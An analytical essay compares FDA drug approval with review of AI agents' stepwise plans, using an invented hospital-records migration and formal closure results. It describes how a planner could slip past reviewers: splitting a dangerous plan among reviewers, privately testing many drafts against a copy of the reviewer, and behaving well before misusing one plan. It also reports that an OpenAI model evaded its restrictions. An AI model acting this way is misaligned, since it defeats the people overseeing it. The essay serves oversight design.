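# Limits of the drug-approval analogy for reviewing stepwise AI plans

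## Drug approval, drug surveillance and the review of AI plans

Drug approval is the process by which a government decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision after the company produces evidence. Once the medicine is on sale, the FDA keeps monitoring it and can restrict it or take it off the market. "Approval plus surveillance" is a convenient name for the whole arrangement.

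Some proposals for safer AI call for a similar check on plans. A plan here is an ordered set of steps that an AI system, the planner, proposes for reaching a goal and may revise. Under these proposals, other systems and people review the plan, and agents with narrow tasks, rather than the planner, carry it out one step at a time. Drug regulation is a natural place to look for a model of this review because it has long dealt with products whose dangers nobody can identify from a description.

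Published comparisons with the FDA mostly concern AI models and products. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, examined how the agency's powers might apply to commercial AI systems and compared them with app-store checks and government purchasing rules. A plan differs from a product on sale, so any lesson drawn from drug regulation for reviewing plans is an inference.

### From animal tests to a marketing decision

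A drug starts as a molecule that a company, the sponsor, has some reason to think will act on a disease. The sponsor first tests it in cells and animals to learn what it does to the body and at what dose it becomes poisonous. Before giving it to people, the sponsor must file an investigational new drug application (IND). According to AI Now Institute, the application contains the study design, the animal data, the lead investigator's qualifications and the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people. If the FDA is not satisfied, it can impose a clinical hold, which stops a trial from starting or continuing. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposes pairing sponsors with academic medical centres and similar institutions when they prepare a first application, partly so that the agency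 needs to impose fewer holds.

Trials in people usually run in three phases. In Phase I, a small group, often healthy volunteers, takes the drug while investigators look for a tolerable dose and early side effects. Phase II tests the drug in patients with the disease and gives a first indication of whether it works. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large, normally randomised trial. A trial is "pivotal" if the approval decision rests on it, and most pivotal trials are Phase III. This order protects people because a drug that does obvious and rapid damage will probably do so while few people are taking it.

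The FDA and the sponsor agree beforehand on the end points, the outcomes that will count as success. A clinical end point measures how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate end point substitutes for a clinical one and can be measured sooner. For example, investigators may measure how much a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

After the trials, the sponsor submits a new drug application with the results, the manufacturing process, the quality controls and a proposed label. FDA staff assess all of it, sometimes with non-binding advice from an outside committee. Because every drug has adverse effects, the agency considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on the label. It can then refuse the application, approve it, or approve it subject to requirements such as limits on distribution or further trials.

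### How much evidence the FDA wants

Congress requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA long read this as requiring two trials. A second trial makes it much less likely that an ineffective drug will pass by chance. At the customary threshold, a drug that does nothing will still produce a positive result in 2.5 percent of trials, or 250 in 10,000. Two independent trials of such a drug will both be positive about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025).

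How much that matters depends on how many candidates are ineffective. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 candidate drugs work and that a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. If each candidate gets one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 ineffective ones pass, so about a fifth of the approvals are mistakes. If each must pass two trials, 81 working drugs get through and, on average, fewer than one ineffective drug. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that one trial at the usual threshold may let through too many false positives when a drug had little chance of working in the first place.

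Since 1997 the FDA has nevertheless had explicit authority to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence. That evidence might be trials of the same drug in a related disease, results from other drugs of its class, or laboratory work on its mechanism. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced in February 2026 that this combination would be the default for new products. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. They argued that researchers now understand a drug's biology well enough to use it as part of the evidence, and that a second trial adds little if both have a poor control group or a dubious end point. They kept the right to demand more where the drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or the trial is flawed.

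That default may be less firm than the announcement suggests. Prasad left the agency in April and Makary in May. Kyle Diamantas, the new acting commissioner, then told a member of Congress that two of their earlier journal articles were not FDA policy or guidance, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. Those articles concerned cell therapies and rare genetic diseases, not the one-trial default.

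The draft guidance of June 2026 puts the single trial first. Sponsors can use either an ordinary trial backed by strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related trials, or a "highly persuasive" trial backed by early-phase data. Lawyers disagree about how much the draft changes. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* says it makes the single trial routine but not the new default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says a single trial is the new default in practice, and that the FDA may now have to justify asking for another. The guidance was still a draft in September, when the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, submitted comments. The FDA has thus announced one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence as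 its default but has not yet confirmed this in final guidance, and the statute is unchanged.

The shift is smaller in practice than it sounds. Of the new molecular entities that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2024, 66 percent relied on a single trial, according to AgencyIQ figures reported in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined all the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals most often relied on one study.

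The new default also relies more on monitoring after approval. Prasad and Makary tied it to a programme for collecting data on all drugs and devices once they are in use. Deva Puranam, a life-sciences adviser and former industry executive, objected in European Pharmaceutical Review that approvals would rest on fragile data and leave later regulators to deal with the harm under pressure. Reviewers of AI plans face a similar choice, since a light review beforehand is tolerable to the extent that someone can catch and stop problems afterwards.

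### After approval

Even a large trial includes far fewer people than will take a successful drug, and it ends on a set date, so rare or slow-developing harms can go undetected until the drug is widely used. The FDA therefore requires manufacturers to report serious and unexpected adverse reactions within 15 days. According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA's Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology reviews these reports, runs its own studies and follows foreign regulators' findings. If a risk emerges, the agency can order the manufacturer to do another study and take action if the manufacturer misses the timetable.

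The responses vary in severity. A warning can be added to the label, or an approved use removed. The FDA can restrict who may prescribe or dispense the drug. It can also send the company a letter, which it publishes. Recalls are common, affecting as many as a thousand prescription drugs in a year. Most are voluntary, whether the manufacturer starts them itself or acts at the FDA's request. Many recalls concern a bad batch, while a withdrawal ends all sales of the drug. These measures all protect people who have not yet taken the drug or can still stop, but they do not help patients whom it has already permanently injured.

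The regulator also reviews changes to the drug itself. A manufacturer that wants to alter an approved drug can file a supplemental application that builds on the evidence already submitted, instead of starting over.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler set out the best-known version of the arrangement in which some AI systems plan, others review and others act. He calls it an open agency and contrasts it with the unitary agent of most stories about dangerous AI, a single system that has its own goals, makes plans internally, where people may be unable to read them, and carries them out.

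In an open agency, people give a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which are systems such as large language models that can produce many different outputs. The models write competing plans, most of which are discarded. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, working on bounded tasks that each have a budget and a deadline, while independent monitors follow the results. The monitors' findings guide revision of the plan. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler leaves the choice among plans to humans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs.

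Drexler expects safety to come more from this structure than from any one component being trustworthy. Planners have to write down their plans because other components must act on them, and reviewers can reject a poorly explained plan. An agent with a small task and a fixed budget has little to gain from pursuing power open-endedly. Methods for making AI systems do what people want are imperfect, but in his view their failures do less damage when no single system both plans and acts.

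An open agency divides roles, but in Drexler's words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and a large and arbitrarily capable AI model could fill any role or all of them. One model could write a plan, criticise it and carry it out in separate sessions, and a chart of the roles would look the same as if three unrelated systems had done the work. Whoever sets up an open agency therefore has to ensure separately that the critics are independent.

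*Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes countering collusion among components by giving them opposed roles, training them differently and limiting what they can say to one another. These measures are a reasonable response to critics that might conspire with the planner. When critics share a blind spot without colluding, different training is the measure that helps. Drug trials present a similar difficulty. FDA notes in its draft that two identical trials can share the same bias, and that two trials of different design may be more persuasive because one flaw is less likely to undermine both.

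### An invented example: moving a hospital's records

The following case is made up. A hospital asks an AI system to move its patient records to a new computer system. Among many routine steps, the plan contains these:

- (a) cut the time for which the hospital keeps backups from 30 days to 7;
- (b) pause the nightly integrity checks, which look for damaged or missing records, for 10 days;
- (c) delete the old database after copying its contents to the new one.

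Each step has an ordinary justification. Backing up two systems at once fills up storage. Checks that run during a migration slow it down and raise false alarms. An abandoned database full of medical histories is a target for thieves.

Now suppose some patients' drug allergies are missing from the copy, and the next integrity check would find the error. The missing entries exist only in the old database and in backups. To keep the dates simple, assume that the copying, the deletion and the start of the pause all happen on the same day, and that the last backup of the old database was made the night before.

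If the hospital drops step (c), the old database is still there and staff can copy it again. If it drops (b), the check finds the error on the first night, when the last good backup still has most of a week before it expires. If it drops (a), the checks resume after 10 days and the backup lasts 30, which leaves almost three weeks for repair. If it keeps all three steps, the last good backup expires about a week after the deletion, about three days before the checks resume, and the allergy records are permanently lost.

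This is a joint harm, which is a harm that two or more steps cause together but none causes alone. Here it takes all three steps. The detection delay, the time between the start of a harm and its discovery by someone who can act on it, is 10 days. The recovery window, the time after a step during which someone can still undo its effects, is about 7 days. In step review, a reviewer judges each step alone and allows it if it looks acceptable, and so could allow (a), (b) and (c). In whole-plan review, a reviewer judges the steps together, including their combined effects, and so might notice that the detection delay is longer than the recovery window.

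### Where drugs and plans correspond

Drexler mentions drug development as a task that would suit an open agency, but he does not compare plan review with drug regulation. The pairings in this table are inferences.

| Drug regulation | Review of an AI plan | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Plan | The migration, with steps (a), (b) and (c) |
| Sponsor | Planner | The AI system that wrote the migration plan |
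| Conditions of use on the label | Limits on time, budget and access | These records only, within a set fortnight |
| Animal tests and early trials | Small simulations | A practice run on dummy records |
| Pivotal trial | Full simulation, or critique by independent reviewers | A rehearsal on a duplicate server; critics read every step |
| Confirmatory evidence | Results of similar plans | Earlier migrations with the same software |
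| FDA's decision | Choice by people whom critics advise | The hospital's head of IT signs off |
| Clinical hold | Hold point | No deletion until someone has checked the copy |
| Surveillance | Execution monitoring | Error logs and complaints from the wards |
| Supplemental application | New review of a changed plan | The planner asks for a longer pause in the checks |
| Withdrawal | Stopping the plan and reversing its steps | Staff restore the old records from backup |

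A hold point is a place in a plan where execution stops until a reviewer allows it to continue. Execution monitoring uses the trajectory, which is the full, ordered record of what an agent was asked, saw and did.

The pairing of the pivotal trial with simulation or critique is the loosest. In a trial, patients take the actual drug, and a control group shows what would have happened without it. A simulation runs the plan in a model of the hospital, which may omit whatever would make the plan fail. A critique is an argument about the plan, not a test of it. Rehearsal on a duplicate server comes closest to a trial, but many plans, such as those for a negotiation, cannot be rehearsed this way. The FDA is comparable to a plan's reviewers only under certain institutional conditions, such as the reviewers having the power to reject the plan.

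Beyond these loose fits, there are three places where the analogy may fail outright.

One difference is that the FDA approves a particular molecule for the uses on its label, and the next batch contains the same molecule, whereas an open agency is designed to revise its plans. In an adaptive plan, the planner chooses or changes later steps after approval, in response to what happens. On the third day of the migration, for example, the planner might find that copying is slow and extend the pause in the integrity checks from 10 days to 20. The reviewers' approval may then no longer apply to what the agents are doing.

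An AI plan can also reach its reviewers in parts, whereas the FDA reviews a molecule as a whole. The storage team might see only the shorter backups, the database team only the paused checks, and the records office only the deletion. This is a split plan, one that someone has divided, on purpose or not, so that no single reviewer sees the combination that matters.

The last limit of the analogy is irreversibility. Surveillance helps when there are future patients to protect and the regulator can still withdraw the drug. The hospital, however, moves its records only once. If the detection delay is longer than the recovery window, the hospital will have no backup left to restore the records from, even though the monitors may report the error accurately and promptly on the day the checks resume.

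## Institutional analysis: the conditions that approval depends on

Calls for an "FDA for AI" go back at least to 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, told a congressional hearing that AI needed an FDA-like regime to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). The White House took up the comparison in May 2026, a month after Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release such models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

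The order that President Trump signed on 2 June did much less. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. It expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days, and that Trump shelved it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others objected.

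In October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, revived the stronger version, saying on a podcast that companies should have to convince a federal regulator that their AI products are safe before releasing them. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as calling the FDA's process, which he said takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, "the very least we should have for AI". Members of Congress have drafted several schemes of their own. After Democrats won both houses in November, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form legislation would take.

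Critics doubt that anyone could run such a regime. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that scientists can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed and the risks are bounded, whereas a language model responds to a nearly infinite range of inputs and nobody can estimate the probability of dangers they haven't thought of. Lyons also expects the cost of compliance to shield large companies from start-ups, and would rather rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that to certify a system beforehand, a regulator would have to anticipate every task, tool and context, including tools that do not exist yet. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of several technology companies,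 would keep testing before release as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of systems in use.

Advocates and critics both discuss models, the products built on them or the companies that make them, and some of their arguments change when applied to plans. Stoica's objection, for instance, is weaker against plan review, because a reviewer has far less to anticipate when the plan names its task, its tools and the place where agents will carry it out.

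### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Many rules do only part of this. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, required developers to report certain test results but did not make release depend on them.

Testing and the regulator's veto support each other. A regulator that can refuse a drug can dictate how the company tests it, because the company needs the results to get approval. Those results give the regulator grounds for refusing.

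By this definition, much of what people might call review of AI plans falls short of approval. Critics who can comment on a plan but cannot stop it are advisers. A manager who can stop it but has only the planner's own description to go on lacks independent evidence. The hospital in the earlier example would have a full approval process if its reviewers could require a rehearsal on a duplicate server, set the terms, and block the migration if the rehearsal went badly.

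Carpenter and Ezell then list what the FDA takes for granted when it does this. The agency can tell what it is regulating and who is responsible for it. It knows roughly which harms to look for and how to measure them. It can see that companies are developing and testing products, and the industry is small and orderly enough for the rules to work. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that frontier AI does not yet meet these conditions, though they think policy and changes in the industry could create some of them.

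### Step, plan or planner

The FDA approves molecules, and the law defines what counts as a new one. Carpenter and Ezell find the unit of approval harder to define for AI models. People can fine-tune a model, or wrap it in software that gives it new abilities, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. A reviewer of plans has to choose whether to approve the step, the plan or the planner.

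The step is the easiest to define. It is short, and similar steps appear in many other plans, so reviewers can learn how often a database deletion, for example, goes wrong. But reviewing steps one at a time can miss harm they cause together, as in the hospital example. OpenAI reached a similar view about monitoring after an unreleased model got around its restrictions during long tasks. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company thinks it is increasingly important to monitor an agent across an entire task, because models have become good at combining harmless-looking actions into something malicious.

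Approving the planner instead of each plan would take far fewer decisions, and its record over many plans would supply data. This option is also the closest to current bills. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House in November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review a powerful model before release and again after substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's framework, which would also license the company itself. But a planner with an excellent record can still write a plan that loses a hospital's allergy records, and even a drug company with a good record must put its next molecule through trials.

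That leaves the plan, the smallest unit that contains the combination of steps. But it is not always clear what a plan includes. If the hospital's storage team shortened the backups last month for unrelated reasons, one of the three dangerous changes is not in the migration plan. Plans are also hard to compare. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same product. Before reviewers can pool migrations at hospitals with different software, they must decide which differences matter.

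A workable unit of approval would probably be the plan plus its setting, which includes the versions of the planner and agents, the systems they may touch, and other people's recent or pending changes to those systems. Reviewers could still check single steps at hold points and count the planner's record as confirmatory evidence. Drug regulation has similar layers, since the FDA approves the product but also inspects the factory. Reviewers would still have to decide how much a plan may change before it needs a new approval, a question that regulators of changing products have also faced.

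### Who answers for a plan

A drug's sponsor is the company that prepares the application and submits it to the regulator, whether or not it discovered the molecule. In the hospital case, three organisations could take or avoid that role: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that built a migration tool on it, and the hospital that runs the tool.

Carpenter and Ezell warn that companies deploying a model may have less expertise than its developer, less money for testing and less access to information about how the model works. The imbalance is smaller for plans, because the hospital knows its own records and backup schedule better than the developer does, and the plan's safety depends on these details. The hospital is the natural sponsor, provided the vendor and the developer tell it what they know about the planner's weaknesses.

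### Listing the harms in advance

Drug regulators know where to look for most harms. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure liver damage, estimates of its probability and a good understanding of its consequences. Carpenter and Ezell regard the lack of anything comparable for catastrophic AI risks as perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI. People who probe AI models for dangerous behaviour tend to test for what they have already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators' stress tests likewise did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

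The list is more manageable for a plan. A reviewer of the migration can write down most of the outcomes the hospital would regret, such as lost records, leaked records, or a system that is down when the emergency department needs it. The ways those outcomes could happen are much harder to list. For example, nobody may have thought about how shorter backups interact with paused checks. A reviewer is more likely to notice that interaction by starting from the outcome and asking what would make a lost record unrecoverable.

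Estimating the probability of harm is even harder. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Twenty rehearsals of a migration without a failure only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below about 14 percent. A simulator could run the plan 3,000 times overnight, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 would then apply only to simulated runs. If the dummy records lack the odd format in which the old system stores some allergies, every run will succeed even if the plan would mishandle those allergies in the real migration.

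### Discarded drafts and failed simulations

Drug trials are hard to run in secret. A company must register the drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and clinics, funders and outside statisticians all know about the trial. In the mathematical models of approval that Carpenter and Ezell draw on, the regulator sees every experiment, but they note that in practice many pivotal trials go unreported.

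A planner can experiment without leaving such traces. In an open agency the critics see the competing plans, but they may not see what each planner tried before submitting, so a plan chosen after many failed drafts can appear to pass at the first attempt. Suppose a review wrongly passes 2.5 percent of unsafe plans, the same rate as for an ineffective drug in a single trial. A planner that can privately try 40 unsafe drafts on a copy of the reviewer has a 64 percent chance of finding one that passes (1 − 0.975<sup>40</sup>), if the drafts pass or fail independently of one another. Similar drafts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still be well above 2.5 percent if the drafts differed much.

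Plans could meet one condition, a complete record of attempts, better than drugs do. Software can log every draft and simulated run with little effort, and the operator can let the planner use a simulator or critic only through the log. Without reading the whole log, reviewers can use the number of failed drafts to judge how sceptical to be and the failed simulations to see what nearly went wrong. The log will still miss whatever the model worked out internally before writing anything down.

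### Stopping unapproved plans

Insurers help the FDA enforce its rules, because they generally pay only for products on an approved list. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that computing power might serve the same purpose for AI models. Training a frontier model occupies a large data centre, and the centre's owner may notice. But a planner can write a plan in minutes on rented hardware, so no regulator could realistically detect dangerous plans being written.

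Approval has to be enforced when agents try to carry out a plan. If reviewers withhold the passwords to a hospital's database until they approve a plan, agents can't carry out an unapproved plan that needs the database. The hospital can enforce this on its own systems, unless it has already given the agents broad access for other work. If a plan uses only public websites, there may be nobody who can withhold access.

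The number of plans is another difficulty. The FDA deals with a manageable number of firms, but oversight still takes many people. In banking, for example, US agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell. One organisation with busy agents might generate thousands of plans a day. AI systems would have to do most of the reviewing, or the organisation would have to exempt plans that seemed unlikely to do harm. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring approval for the largest AI projects before training and again before deployment, lists filtering out safe models as one of its five main challenges. A filter for plans would have an extra weakness, because a planner could split a dangerous plan into parts that each qualify for the exemption.

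### Why a drug company behaves, and whether a planner would

The prospect of a veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. Carpenter and Ezell also describe a longer-term effect. A drug company usually has other drugs in development, and the newest ones earn the most, partly because of patents. Even a rich company therefore depends on future FDA decisions, and approval is more likely and faster if the agency thinks well of the company.

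The threat of losing future approvals can deter a company from hiding a bad result. Let *g* be what the company gains by hiding it, *p* the chance that the regulator finds out, and *V* the value of the future approvals it would then lose. Leaving fines and lawsuits aside, hiding the result pays only if *g* is greater than *pV*. If, for illustration, *g* is $200 million, *p* is 20 percent and *V* is $2 billion, the expected loss is $400 million, so the company does better to disclose the result. For a company with one drug and nothing else in development, *V* is close to zero, so this threat does little to deter it.

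The FDA also seems to have less leverage over a company after approving its drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

*V* is hard to determine for a planner. A language model that writes one plan and stops has no stake in future approvals unless training has given it one, and its developer may replace it within months. Developers could train planners to win approval, but this would reward whatever wins it, which might be careful testing or a persuasive write-up. A planner with long-term aims could also behave well through hundreds of plans and then misuse the one for which *g* was large enough.

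The operator can still stop using a planner that has written a bad plan. This protects later users whether or not the prospect of removal affects the planner's behavior. But it doesn't help the victims of the first bad plan, and it requires someone to trace the harm back to the planner.

The companies behind planners are easier to influence, because they change their behaviour when a government can block a release. In June the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted.

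AI companies may not change their behavior the way drug companies do. The FDA's power leads to better testing because drug companies know which tests it wants. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement for AI a licensing system in disguise and complains that there is no public standard for what makes a model safe. If that is right, AI companies have reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

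The same pressure would apply to plans only if a company needed approval for many valuable plans from a reviewer it did not control. When a company reviews its own agents' plans, every refusal costs the reviewer's employer money. Reviewers funded by a whole industry have a milder version of this problem. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI testing body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US stockbrokers. According to Kahn, FINRA's former enforcement chief has complained that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay fines than to comply. In the year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, it labelled none, although a consultancy counted at least 13 that qualified.

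Lyons thinks reputation can achieve much of this without a regulator, and points out that Anthropic voluntarily held back Mythos. That is fair evidence about a famous company and a widely reported model, but much weaker evidence about routine plans, because nobody may ever connect a missing allergy record with the company whose planner scheduled its deletion.

### What transfers to plans

Plan reviewers therefore cannot count on pooled data from thousands of identical cases, or on a planner being deterred by the risk to its next approval. Other parts of drug approval do not depend on either condition.

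The burden of proof can rest on whoever proposes the plan, but some current AI bills are weaker than drug law on this point. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer could deploy if the government failed to finish in time. A draft bill from Anthropic would put the burden on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The danger would also have to be foreseeable, imminent and very large, with more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. For plans with irreversible steps, the drug rule is safer because it would make agents wait until the reviewers have answered.

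Independent review also transfers, but it requires more than a separate unit on the organization chart. The hospital could give the final decision to its patient-safety office, which is not responsible for the migration's budget or deadline, and use critics that do not share the planner's training.

Those reviewers can specify the evidence before anyone produces it, as the FDA does when it agrees on endpoints with a sponsor. For example, they might require every allergy entry in the old database to appear in the new one. If a planner's rehearsal fails that test, the planner cannot then offer the speed of the copying as evidence instead.

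Phase I trials limit the first exposure to a drug, and the same principle works for plans that divide into similar parts. For example, the agents could move one ward's records first and leave the old database in place. The pilot would have to last until an integrity check had run, or it would not show whether any entries were missing. Some plans, such as one to make a single large payment, cannot be tried on a small scale first.

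Approval can also be limited to a stated use, such as specific agents working with specific records for one fortnight. The FDA depends heavily on doctors and other professionals for what happens to a drug after approval, whereas the hospital can enforce its limits directly by issuing passwords that open only the databases named in the plan and expire when the fortnight ends.

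## Formal results: why approving each step does not approve the plan

The hospital's migration plan passes step review because no single step loses a record. Logicians have a standard way to describe this kind of failure, which also helps identify when a reviewer can safely judge steps one at a time.

### What a set of steps can lead to

Suppose we list the states that might arise during a plan, such as an agent having a password or a backup having expired, together with rules for how some states lead to others. A rule takes effect only when all its preconditions are present. The closure of a starting set of states is that set plus everything the rules can eventually produce from it. We find it by applying every rule whose preconditions are present, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears.

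*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses closures to study AI systems that combine many tools. In one example, an agent books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the customer's request and looking up the customer's profile. Understanding the request lets it search for flights and hotels and check the visa rules. The two searches and the profile let it work out the best price. After five rounds, the agent has all 12 capabilities in the example. The last is offering a discounted package, which it can do only once it can book the flight, book the hotel and quote for insurance.

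The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is the smallest set that contains *A* and the results of every rule whose preconditions it contains. Some states are forbidden, such as a patient's record being lost for good. *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains no forbidden state.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. His proof is an example with three elements, *u*, *v* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden and the only rule is that *u* and *v* together produce *f*. Then:

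- cl({*u*}) = {*u*}, which is safe;
- cl({*v*}) = {*v*}, which is safe;
- cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*}, which is unsafe.

Separate reviews can fail only when some rule has several preconditions that must hold together, which Spera calls a conjunctive dependency. If every rule had a single precondition, we could trace any forbidden state back through a chain of single causes to one starting element, and whoever reviewed that element would have found the problem.

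Spera acknowledges that this mathematical observation is not new. Logicians know it from rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine several minor permissions into a major one. His paper is a preprint. He works for the AI company Minerva CQ, and according to the paper, a provisional patent covers its methods. These facts don't weaken the theorem, because anyone can check a three-element proof, but the paper's other claims deserve more caution.

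### The hospital plan, one subset at a time

The hospital's plan needs one more element than Spera's example. The table lists every combination of the plan's three steps: (a) 7-day instead of 30-day backups, (b) a 10-day pause in integrity checks, and (c) deletion of the old database. As before, the new copy lacks some allergy entries.

| Steps carried out | What saves the allergy entries |
|---|---|
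| (a) | The old database still exists |
| (b) | The old database still exists |
| (c) | A check finds the error on the first night, and the backup lasts 30 days |
| (a) and (b) | The old database still exists |
| (a) and (c) | A check finds the error on the first night, and the backup has about 6 days left |
| (b) and (c) | The checks resume after 10 days, and the backup has about 20 days left |
| (a), (b) and (c) | Nothing: the backup expires about 3 days before the checks resume |

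The plan passes all three single-step checks and all three pairwise checks, and fails only when a reviewer checks the three steps together. Checking every triple wouldn't solve the problem in general either, because someone could construct a similar example with four or more steps.

The loss follows from three smaller rules. Steps (a) and (b) together cause backups to expire before anyone checks for errors. Step (c) leaves the backups holding the only good copy. Those two conditions together produce the loss. Each rule has at most two preconditions, yet the harm still takes three steps. A reviewer who looked only at (a) and (b) could have noticed that backups would expire too early and forbidden that condition by itself. The hospital would then also have to refuse some harmless plans, such as one that includes (a) and (b) but keeps the old database.

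The loss also requires an error in the copy, which is not a step in the plan. A reviewer who leaves the error out of the starting set because nobody knows of one will find the plan safe. The starting set therefore has to include mistakes that could plausibly have happened already.

In Spera's framework, every subset of a safe set is safe, so leaving out a step can never do harm. In a real plan, leaving out the step in which staff compare the copy with the original can do harm. The framework also treats states as permanent, whereas real backups expire. A reviewer can get around both problems by describing the states more fully, for example as "nobody has compared the copy with the original" or "backups last 7 days". But if the planner then shortens the pause from 10 days to 5, the reviewer needs a different rule.

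### Counting the combinations

A plan with 10 steps has 45 pairs of steps and 120 triples. A plan with 40 steps has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. At one minute each, a reviewer of the 40-step plan would need 13 hours for the pairs and about four working weeks for the triples, and could still miss a harm that takes four steps in combination.

A complete list of rules would make this unnecessary. The reviewer could put all 40 steps into the starting set and compute one closure, in time roughly proportional to the size of the list. Within the model, a clean result would also clear every pair and triple, since subsets of a safe set are safe. For most plans, though, nobody has such a list, and the hard part is knowing that steps such as short backups and paused checks interact at all.

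If the closure contains a forbidden state, the reviewer will want to know which steps are responsible. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one element is removed. The hospital's three steps are an example. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method for it is known. He repeats the claim in a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026).

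The claim appears to be wrong, because his own closure algorithm gives a fast method, which is to compute the closure of the whole set and then compute it again with each element left out in turn. That takes four runs for the hospital's three steps and 41 runs for a set of 40. The problem could be coNP-complete only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Another of his theorems, that each added capability brings diminishing returns, fails on his own three-element example, where *u* and *v* each add one element to the closure when added alone but three when added together.

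Listing every minimal unsafe set can be infeasible because there may be so many. Suppose a hospital has 20 protections against losing a record, and the record is lost if all 20 fail. A plan has 40 steps, two for each protection, either of which could disable it. This plan has 2<sup>20</sup> minimal unsafe sets, which is more than a million. Reviewers can reject the plan without the full list, but they might want it to find the smallest change that would make the plan safe.

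All of this assumes that each step has a known effect. AI agents can also write and run programs, which makes the problem much harder. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs one program and, if it ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether this agent is safe, a reviewer must know whether the first program will finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can answer that question for every program. A method does exist if the agent's memory, the values it handles and its running time all have limits, but in the worst case it may take impractically long.

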